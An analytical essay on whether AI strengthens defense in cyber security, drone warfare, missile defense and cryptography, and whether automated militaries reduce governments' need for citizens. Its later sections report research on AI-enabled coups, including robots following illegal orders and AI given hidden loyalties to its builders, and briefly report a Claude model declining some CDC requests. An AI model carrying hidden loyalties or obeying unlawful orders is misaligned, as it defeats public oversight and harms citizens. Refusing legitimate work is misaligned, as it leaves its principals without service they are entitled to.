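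West Germany also used its safety to work toward a settlement. In 1970 it signed a treaty that accepted Poland's western border in practice, giving up hope of recovering land where millions of its citizens had been born. Chancellor Willy Brandt could do this partly because few people thought a concession would lead to a Soviet invasion. But strong protection can make compromise seem unnecessary. Israel and the Palestinians held no formal talks on a final peace between 2014 and the war that began in 2023, and some Israeli critics had warned that Iron Dome was making the conflict too easy to live with.

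## Does AI favor defenders, and who controls the defenses?

Political scientists use the term *offense-defense balance* for how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis framed it in terms of money, asking how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on forces that can attack. If the answer is less than a dollar, defense is dominant, and a country can make itself safe without outspending its enemy.

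Jervis also asked whether states can distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress can't invade, so neighbors have little reason to fear it, but a tank can be used to hold ground or take it. He thought the world was safest when defense was cheaper than offense and states could tell them apart. AI often doesn't meet the second condition, because a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help someone fix it or rob the bank.

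### What it costs to stop a drone

Russia builds large numbers of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that each one costs about $35,000. Ukraine can shoot it down with a Patriot missile or with a small interceptor drone that costs about $2,500. In September 2025 the US Army ordered 1,970 of the newest Patriot interceptors for $9.8 billion, or about $5 million each.

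Some shots miss, so the useful comparison is

*cost ratio = (price of one shot ÷ chance that it hits) ÷ price of the attacking weapon*

The attacker has the advantage when the defender's cost divided by the attacker's is above 1. Even if every Patriot hit its target, this ratio would be about 143. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported that interceptor drones made about 6,300 flights in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or roughly one for every four flights. At that rate, the defender spends about $10,500 per drone destroyed, and the ratio is 0.3 if the target was a Shahed.

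The true figure could be higher or lower. Some interceptors probably came back unused, and some of the targets were cheaper than a Shahed. The price leaves out radars and crews. Russia can also change the ratio by mixing in decoys that cost about $10,000, which brings it to about 1, or by sending jet-powered Shaheds that are too fast for many interceptor drones.

The ratio also leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. It could make sense to fire a $5 million missile to save a $20 million transformer, but nobody could do that for every drone. Russia launched 810 drones on a single night in September 2025. If Ukraine had fired one Patriot at each, the US Army's whole order would have lasted less than three such nights.

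### When both sides spend more

The balance between attack and defense can change even if the technology stays the same. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), argued that in some kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, an attacker can find gaps in a long frontier when both armies are small, but once the armies are large enough for the defender to cover the whole frontier, extra troops help the defender more.

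They thought the same could happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws it has found and the defender has missed. If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). At 50 percent, it can expect 25. At 90 percent, the number falls to 9, and at 99 percent it is about 1. So if both sides get better tools, software could become less safe for some years and then much safer.

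This example assumes that the two sides search independently and that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If both sides use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and whoever looks first has the advantage.

### Computer security

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 organizations access so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar.

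Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, said the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were as serious, or nearly as serious, as the model had estimated.

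Very few of these flaws had been fixed. Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to the maintainers of the open-source projects, who had patched 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The report came early in the 90 days that Anthropic normally allows before it publishes a flaw, so the number patched should have risen since. But in the example above, where each side finds 90 percent of the flaws, a defender who fixed only one in seven of those it found, as these maintainers had, would leave the attacker 78 usable flaws instead of 9.

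Companies fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects do. Customers of a separate Anthropic security product used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteers maintain much open-source code, and they have to check each report and write a fix that doesn't break anything.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and he objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review of the public evidence, partly supports him. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organizations reported in May was 262 percent above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so extra searching may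 explain much of the rise. In curl, heavily checked software that several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI, however, found a clear jump in exploit ability. It combined about fifteen tests and placed Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Only one of the tests was specifically about defense, so researchers know much more about how well AI can attack than about how well it can detect and stop attacks.

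*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But according to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. This matters for the balance between attackers and defenders because the organizations most at risk may be those with old software and no security staff, such as small hospitals.

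The companies that build these models expect attackers to catch up soon. In August 2026, more than 100 firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that the letter also described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help fix weaknesses that had built up over years.

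That window exists because a few companies control access. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Glasswing a "differential access program". Anthropic chose the partners, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it added about 150 organizations in June after working with the US government and others. OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it said it would at first limit its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

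Restricting access to the strongest model gives defenders a head start, but it also means a private company decides who counts as a defender. A hospital in Estonia benefits when a partner repairs software the hospital uses, but it can't search its own systems with the model unless the company agrees, and Estonian voters have no say over the company. Once the hospital installs a fix, though, neither Anthropic nor the American government can take it away, and the fix works without any AI running. By contrast, a hospital that relied on a company's AI to watch its network for intruders would lose that protection as soon as the company cut it off.

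### Drones over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has shown more than any other what cheap drones can do, and AI helps both sides there. Most attack drones near the front carry a camera and a small bomb, and a pilot steers them by radio. The usual defense is jamming, which cuts the pilot's link in the last few hundred meters, but software that locks on to a target lets the drone finish the attack alone. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

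So in a single encounter between a drone and a truck, AI helps the attacker. But AI also seems to make territory harder to take. Drones have made it very dangerous to move within 10 or 20 kilometers of the front, and an advancing army has to move more than one that is dug in. The Institute for the Study of War estimated that Russia captured about 4,800 square kilometers in 2025, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, while suffering enormous losses. Ukraine's mines, artillery and infantry also slowed the advance. This matters for Gibler's theory because people fear occupation most, and a weapon that kills individual soldiers can make occupation harder.

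Far from the front, defenders protect cities and power stations against drones like the Shahed. Ukraine has installed nearly 10,000 microphones, at about $400 to $500 each, to pick up the sound of the engines. Software works out each drone's path and sends it to crews with machine guns and other weapons. General James Hecker, who then commanded US air forces in Europe, said in 2024 that such crews had shot down 80 of 84 drones during one attack. On the night Russia launched 810 drones, Ukraine's air force said it had shot down or jammed 747.

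Even such high rates leave some damage every night. If nine in ten Shaheds fail, Russia spends about $350,000 for each one that hits, less than the price of most cruise missiles. Russia can therefore afford to continue, and Ukrainians still spend their nights in shelters.

Nobody has sole control over these defenses. Hundreds of Ukrainian firms make drones, and volunteers pay for many of them. In late 2025 the government began letting companies that run critical sites form their own air defense teams under the air force's command. This arrangement is closer to the decentralized defense Buterin wants than any national missile shield would be.

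Yet foreigners control some essential parts of Ukraine's defense. Many drone components come from China, and Ukrainian units depend heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to press its government toward peace talks. Even a country that owns all its interceptors can lose much of its defense if an ally stops sharing data.

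Drones have reduced the number of people it takes to destroy a target, but armies still need people. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, has said that his units make up about 2 percent of the army and account for about a third of the targets it hits. Infantry still hold the trenches, most interceptor drones still need a pilot, and somebody has to launch, repair and move the interceptors.

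### Missile defense and Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a shield meant to protect the whole United States from ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles, partly with interceptors in orbit. His administration later called it Golden Dome. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be working within about three years. The general in charge, Michael Guetlein, raised the estimate to $185 billion in March 2026.

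Outside estimates are much higher. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors alone would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over twenty years, for a system that could stop one or two missiles from a smaller enemy such as North Korea.

The reason is mostly orbital mechanics. An interceptor in orbit would try to hit a missile during the few minutes its engines burn. Interceptors circle the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to reach the missile in time. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten solid-fuel missiles launched close together would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 1,600 per missile. If an enemy built an eleventh missile, the defender would need many more interceptors.

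AI can help missile defense by tracking many objects at once, helping to tell warheads from decoys and choosing which interceptor to fire, but it can't put a satellite in the right place. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as a person, won't provide a perfect defense against nuclear attack. Attackers can use decoys, vary their plans or deliver a bomb some other way, and the defender can never test the system against a real attack. Fearon's chapter is in RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

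AI models have improved quickly, so a limit on what they can do in 2025 may not last. But Fearon's argument depends less on the quality of the defender's software than on the attacker's freedom to change tactics, and an attacker would have AI too.

Missile defense works better against shorter-range missiles and small raids, though it is expensive. In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in twelve days, and Israel said it and its allies had stopped 86 percent of those it tried to intercept. CNN reported that the United States used more than 100 THAAD interceptors to help, about a quarter of its stock. At about $12.7 million each, those alone cost well over $1 billion.

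A national shield may also fail Jervis's other test, whether defense can be told apart from offense. A country might be more willing to strike first if its shield could stop a weakened counterattack, so its rivals may see the shield as part of an attack. Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilizing in a joint statement in May 2025, and they may build more missiles in response.

Missile defense needs very few operators. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles, and the unit that runs them says that 300 soldiers defend 300 million people. A Patriot battery has about 90 soldiers, but three can operate its control station during combat. Thousands of others, mostly employees of private firms, build and maintain the equipment.

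Control is just as concentrated. A missile arrives within minutes, so a legislature can't vote on each launch, and the president and a chain of officers must set the rules beforehand. Suppliers also have power over allies. In July 2025 the Pentagon briefly held back Patriot interceptors promised to Ukraine. Reuters reported that year that SpaceX had proposed selling its part of Golden Dome as a subscription, so the government would pay for access without owning the system. Musk denied it. If a government agreed to such terms, a private company might be able to switch off part of the country's defenses.

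| | Does AI now help attack or defense? | Who owns it, and who can switch it off? | How many people does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Attack for now, because finding and exploiting flaws has become easier faster than fixing them. Defense may gain if repairs catch up. | A few AI companies decide who gets the strongest models, and the US government can delay them. Installed repairs stay. | Few to find flaws, many skilled programmers to fix them |
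| Drones near the front | It helps drones to hit, but the result has made land harder to capture. | Ukraine's army and many small firms, with foreign satellites and parts | Small crews for the drones, and still a large army |
| Long-range drones | Defense, where interceptors are cheap and plentiful. Some drones still get through. | Mostly the state, with some private teams. Allies can withhold data. | Thousands, in many small crews |
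| Missile defense | Some help to defense against small raids. Attack keeps a large advantage with long-range nuclear missiles. | The national executive, and the countries or firms that supply it | A few hundred operators, plus industry |

The table gives little evidence that AI has already produced defensive dominance. AI has come closest with cheap drones, where many people still take part in the defense. Missile defense systems need the fewest citizens, and attackers still have the greatest advantage there.

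### When defense puts pressure on science

Almost everybody uses encryption, a defense that scrambles messages, payments and medical records so that only someone with the right key can read them. It is cheap, and it protects people from criminals, foreign spies and their own government. Its strength depends on nobody knowing a quick way to solve certain mathematical problems.

AI has become good at looking for such shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The attack harmed no working systems. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and told the US government.

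On December 2, 2026, American security agencies revealed that these discoveries existed. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, urged a faster move to "post-quantum" encryption, which relies on different mathematics and should withstand future quantum computers. The next day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused research on breaking codes at the NSA's request. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, added that Google had paused too and Anthropic had been holding back since October.

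According to the same Reuters story, the NSA was also considering further controls. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance to do sensitive work on cryptography, the agency might see important findings first, and companies might have to stop customers from using AI to search for weaknesses. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The United States rarely requires clearances for theoretical science, and it tried and failed to control advanced encryption programs in the 1990s.

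VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the agency was concerned because the companies, though they had not broken the encryption, thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, that the administration had rejected or pulled back several, and that the result was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He still thought the government had handled the matter sensibly.

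On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement that did not mention a pause (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, several years early.

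The day before, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, had replied to the calls for restraint in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about when they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, but she objects to slowing discovery itself, because people trust an encryption method when many experts have tried to break it and failed, and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, although it's not obvious which way that would push her here.

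The companies quoted her in their statement but kept their methods secret, which is consistent with her view on disclosure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further toward the NSA's position. He told a podcast that encryption was something of a special case, and that the government had been right to claim the power to decide how this research happens and who sees it.

Secrecy has helped defenders before. While designing a national encryption standard in the 1970s, IBM discovered a powerful method of attack. It strengthened the standard against the method and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Outside researchers rediscovered it more than ten years later. But telling the NSA about weaknesses first is also risky, because the agency can use them to spy instead of having them repaired. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Hackers obtained its tool for exploiting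 the flaw and published it in 2017, and other attackers used the tool in a wave of ransomware that disrupted British hospitals.

Goldwasser's argument that restraint won't stop adversaries is strongest if they are close to making the same discoveries. If finishing the work takes computing power that only a few companies have, a pause might delay everyone by some months, which could be useful while banks and governments replace their encryption. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its encryption standards and could test the new ones before relying on them. This would justify a short pause on attacks against the old methods, but not a permanent system of clearances, which would also keep independent researchers from testing the new ones.

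The episode resembles the American surveillance programs of the Cold War more than the fights over taxes and conscription that Friedberg describes. Congress doesn't seem to have voted on any of it. The restrictions fell on a few researchers at three companies, who were mostly willing to cooperate. The public learned of the restrictions from reporters months after they began. A real danger led the executive to claim a new power in a matter of defense, and almost nobody had to give anything up for it.

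### Cheap weapons and central control

A harder version of this problem arises if AI lets small groups make weapons that could kill millions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Among millions of people, a few would use it. He argued that a civilization could survive such a discovery only if it could stop nearly everyone from acting on it, perhaps by constantly monitoring them all. He described a system in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software and human officers would monitor the feeds. He did not recommend building this, but he thought some discoveries could make it preferable to the alternative.

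Fearon thinks the main danger from AGI is that individuals and small groups will gain access to biological, chemical and radiological weapons. He expects nuclear states to remain unable to protect themselves from each other. If he is right, governments would have a strong reason to control powerful AI themselves, decide who may use it and watch what people do with it.

Buterin argues that strong defenses could remove that reason. If filtered air kept a new virus from spreading indoors, one person with a laboratory would be much less dangerous, and the government would have less need to know who owned laboratories.

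Defenses would have to be extremely good if AI enabled many more people to make weapons. Suppose 1,000 people in the world can make a dangerous virus, and each year one in 10,000 of them attempts an attack. There will be an attempt about every ten years. If defenses stop 90 percent of attempts, one succeeds about every hundred years. If AI raises the number of capable people to a million, there will be about 100 attempts a year, and defenses would have to stop 99.99 percent of them to keep the same rate of one success per century. They would also have to work against every kind of weapon, since attackers could choose whichever one the defenders had neglected.

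Few defenses are that reliable alone, so governments would probably combine several, and some of these require monitoring. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous virus, but they then have to examine every order and, for some, identify the customer. AI companies can stop their models from helping with weapons, but their software then has to examine what users ask. For security work, Anthropic lets professionals use its models without some of the usual restrictions, but only after they join a verification program.

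Controlling military AI by agreement between countries could require even more intrusive monitoring. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems easy to distinguish from civilian ones. This would reduce inspections but let a small group of governments and firms set the rules for everyone else.

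Whether a defense reduces the need for central control depends on whether it protects against attacks directly or works by watching people. Filtered air, repaired software and good encryption protect against an attack no matter who is behind it, and people can use them without telling the government anything. Order checks, network monitoring and filters on AI models involve watching people, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and their operators learn more about the public as the defense improves. Testing a whole city's wastewater can detect an outbreak without identifying anyone, but officials could use the same method to watch particular people by sampling single buildings.

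## Would governments with automated defenses still need their citizens?

Rulers who needed willing soldiers have sometimes granted political rights in exchange. If machines did the fighting, rulers would have no reason to offer that bargain. Von Knebel reviewed research on why democracies arose and concluded that elites mostly shared power because it served their own interests. They needed people to fight wars, fund them and, later, do skilled work in industry. He expects automation to weaken these needs, so that rulers would give something up by allowing voting rights and get little in return.

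This may explain why rulers would stop granting rights, but most democracies granted them long ago. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the vote works as a reward because the elite can't easily take it back. Anyone trying to end a democracy would still have to get past courts, elections and opposition parties, and would need a lot of help.

The experience of countries that stopped conscription is somewhat reassuring. The United States ended its draft in 1973, France ended compulsory service in 2001, and Germany suspended it in 2011. None of them took away anyone's vote as a result. But they all kept armies of human volunteers, and their governments still relied largely on taxes on ordinary people's earnings. Full automation would reduce governments' reliance on their citizens much further than ending the draft did.

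### Fewer people who can refuse

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can desert, leak or strike. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do all of their jobs while obeying one person, which could help that person seize power.

In one of its scenarios, tensions with a rival power are rising, and the armed forces buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and everyone is in a hurry. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Some robots will then carry out an illegal order that could enable a coup, even if nobody was planning one when the armed forces bought the robots.

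In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also fears that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to reject.

There is good historical evidence that such refusals matter. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers fired on crowds one day and mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within a week. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. Campaigns did much better when soldiers and police changed sides. Robots would have no relatives in the crowd to give them a reason to do so.

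Human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard, though. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialed him, and other officers took the troops in. The troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

Forethought also worries that a coup could succeed before an army is fully automated. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene, so a usurper might need to control only a fraction of the forces. The people who build the AI could also give it a hidden loyalty. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are the most likely to do this, especially if they have already replaced their engineers with AI that doesn't question orders.

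All of this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including robots that can do everything a soldier does. Forethought considered such AI plausible within five to ten years. Ukraine uses more drones than almost any other country and is still short of infantry, so the danger lies mostly with the armies governments may have in the future.

### Defensive tools at home

A government can use some defenses against its own people long before it can do without soldiers. Interceptor missiles, like Hintze's navies, are of little use for policing a city, but face-recognition software works on anyone. In 2022 Ukraine began using Clearview AI's software to identify dead Russian soldiers and check for infiltrators. American police also use it to look for suspects.

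The best evidence on why governments buy such tools comes from China. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of local unrest with government contracts and found that local authorities bought more face-recognition AI after unrest. The purchases seem to have reduced later unrest, because weather that usually brings people out to protest led to less unrest where authorities had bought more. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software for both the state and private customers.

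The same four economists also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy this technology from China, especially in years of unrest at home, and that their institutions tended to get worse at about the same time. The second finding is only a correlation. A government already becoming more repressive will probably buy cameras, whether or not the cameras then make it worse.

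More recent cases fit the pattern, though they add little to the statistical evidence. In March 2025 United Nations investigators reported that Iran was using drones and face recognition to enforce its headscarf rules for women, which had set off mass protests in 2022. The same month, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed a ban on the Budapest Pride march and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. More than 100,000 people marched anyway that June, and the police later said they would take no action against ordinary participants. The software could have identified many of them, but the government would have had to fine a very large number of people in full view of the rest of Europe.

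None of these governments bought the tools to defend against a foreign attack. But a country that builds AI defenses will own a lot of similar equipment, and its officials will have a reason for keeping it running that voters find hard to dispute. Amodei points out another problem. AI could infer the most private details of people's lives from information that is already widely available, and laws that restrict what officials may collect do little to stop them from making such inferences.

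### Who would rulers still need?

Commenters argued the opposite case at length in 2026 under an online essay called *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*. The essay itself retells a familiar story in which armored horsemen suited aristocracies, and guns, which ordinary people could use, brought democracy back. It suggests that mass-produced smart weapons could reverse this, since robot soldiers may follow orders that people would balk at.

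One reply was that pikemen, longbowmen and gunpowder had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, centuries before democracy. This objection seems right, but the delay is less surprising if what mattered was the size of armies, as Onorato and colleagues' figures suggest, because armies of millions were not possible before railways.

Another commenter argued that the hard part of taking over a country is occupying it. Soldiers can seize a mine or a factory, but a hostile population can sabotage it for years, and robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people to accept a government. A ruler facing mass protest at home has a similar problem. He can make concessions, which gives the protesters some power, or use force and risk something like an occupation of his own country. The commenter guessed, without giving a source, that governments lose such fights between 5 and 20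 percent of the time, and mentioned Nepal, where protesters brought down the government in 2025. Protests in Iran a few months before the discussion had failed.

Others in the discussion answered that a ruler might stop caring whether people accept him. If robots can guard the mines and build more robots, he needs the land but not the people on it. The two sides nearly agreed on how this works but differed on whether a government would be willing to kill or drive out a population that kept resisting. One side assumed few would, and the other was less sure.

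This means the need for legitimacy protects people least from the most brutal rulers. It might still protect the citizens of an established democracy fairly well, because the people a would-be dictator relies on, including AI engineers, live among the population and depend on an ordinary economy. But it protects only against the worst outcomes, since a government could read everyone's messages and pack the courts without provoking anything like an insurgency.

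#### Cheap drones

Weapons may also spread power. One commenter thought the future would depend on whether the most effective fighter turned out to be a young engineer with a small drone or an executive with a frontier AI model worth billions. If it were the engineer, governments would have to win over a large class of skilled young people, as Athens had to please the rowers of its warships. If it were the executive, they would need to please only a few executives and some thousands of engineers.

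Von Knebel similarly allows that rulers might keep sharing power to avoid revolt if groups outside the state could get autonomous weapons. But he doubts that armed citizens have done much for democracy so far. Countries with many guns in private hands are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who had about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO aircraft to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi.

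Drones that anyone can build would also frighten governments and their voters. Bostrom's argument about cheap weapons applies here, since the case for surveillance of private spaces grows stronger as more people become able to kill a crowd with a drone built at home. Ukraine's small firms and volunteer crews are a more promising model because the government knows who they are and needs them. Their influence comes much more from being needed than from having drones.

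#### Taxpayers and engineers

Even a country defended entirely by machines has to pay for them. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of the United States government's revenue. While that remains true, a government that wants a $185 billion missile shield needs tens of millions of people to earn wages and file honest returns. Von Knebel thinks this dependence may still give citizens some protection once the government no longer needs them as soldiers.

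The protection would weaken if AI also replaced much of the workforce, since the government's money would then come from a few companies. Von Knebel compares this to the Gulf monarchies, where oil pays for the state and rulers give citizens generous services but little say in government. He thinks such autocracies could be unusually stable. The comparison is a bit too pessimistic for countries that are already democratic. Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one.

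Skilled workers are harder to replace for now, because AI development still depends on scarce talent that countries compete for. But von Knebel notes that this gives power to a small educated group, not to the public. Even that group may not be secure, since Amodei says AI models already write most of the code at the major AI companies.

### A toy model

The hopeful argument and the pessimistic one can both be right about how things work and still disagree about the result. A very simple model shows why:

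*change in liberty = a × fall in threat − b × fall in dependence on citizens*

Here *a* is how much liberty a country gains when threat falls by one point, and *b* is how much it loses when its government's dependence on citizens falls by one point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI defense cuts both threat and dependence by 6 points and that *a* is 1. Liberty then rises by 3 (6 − 3) if *b* is 0.5 but falls by 3 (6 − 9) if *b* is 1.5. Whether AI defense makes the country more liberal therefore depends on *b*, and nobody knows its real value.

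The kind of defense matters too, because threat and dependence needn't fall by the same amount:

| Invented case | Fall in threat | Fall in dependence | *a* | *b* | Change in liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall equally, and liberty rests little on dependence | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | +3 |
| Both fall equally, and liberty rests heavily on dependence | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Cheap interceptors with thousands of crew members | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | +3 |
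| Missile shield with few operators, and a neighbor that still claims the land | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

In the third row, the country gains liberty overall because its defense still uses many people, even though its liberty depends heavily on the government needing its citizens. In the last row, the shield works, but people still fear the neighboring country, so there is little gain in liberty to offset the loss.

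Artabe and colleagues found a modest link between threat and repression, which gives a rough idea of *a*, though a fall in threat may not undo what a rise has done. The closest evidence for *b*, though not comparable, is Ingesson and colleagues' result on conscripts in wartime, which concerns countries that hadn't yet given all men the vote. The experience of countries that ended conscription suggests *b* is small, at least while a government still needs volunteers and taxes.

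The model has several important flaws. It is linear, so cutting an army from 100,000 soldiers to 90,000 has the same effect as cutting it from 10,000 to none. If Forethought is right, almost all the danger comes from the last cut, which leaves nobody to refuse orders. A country could then automate for twenty years, see no harm, and wrongly conclude that replacing its remaining soldiers would be safe.

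The model also treats *b* as fixed, but dependence helps people only if they can use it as leverage. Stalin badly needed his soldiers but gave them no political rights, so *b* was close to zero there. The model adds the two effects as if they were separate, but a government that faces less danger needs its citizens less even without AI. It also has no term for the cameras, so it leaves out the possibility that a government might depend on its people as much as ever and still become better at controlling them.

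### Can a developer refuse, as a soldier can?

If soldiers disappear from the chain of command, the people who build the machines are among the few left who could refuse. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees tried, signing a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies, including Palantir, continued the work. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

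A much larger test came in 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Their terms of use allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

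In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

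On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work as a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

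#### The August ruling and the appeal

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for the company on most points. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing official policy, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law Hegseth had used, which covers the risk of an adversary sabotaging military systems, didn't apply to Anthropic. Lin noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

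Her ruling protects a developer's right to criticize the government far more than the developer's power to control how its AI is used. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. She also found that Anthropic had no practical way to enforce its limits, because once it delivered a model, it couldn't change it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asked it. Unlike a soldier, who can refuse when he sees the crowd, Anthropic had to refuse before it knew what anyone would do with Claude.

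On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, said the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic's refusal. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an "overly constrained" model could shut down mid-operation. Lin had found no evidence that Anthropic could switch Claude off. But a model can also decline a task because of how its makers trained it, as an ordinary commercial version of Claude did in 2025 with some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

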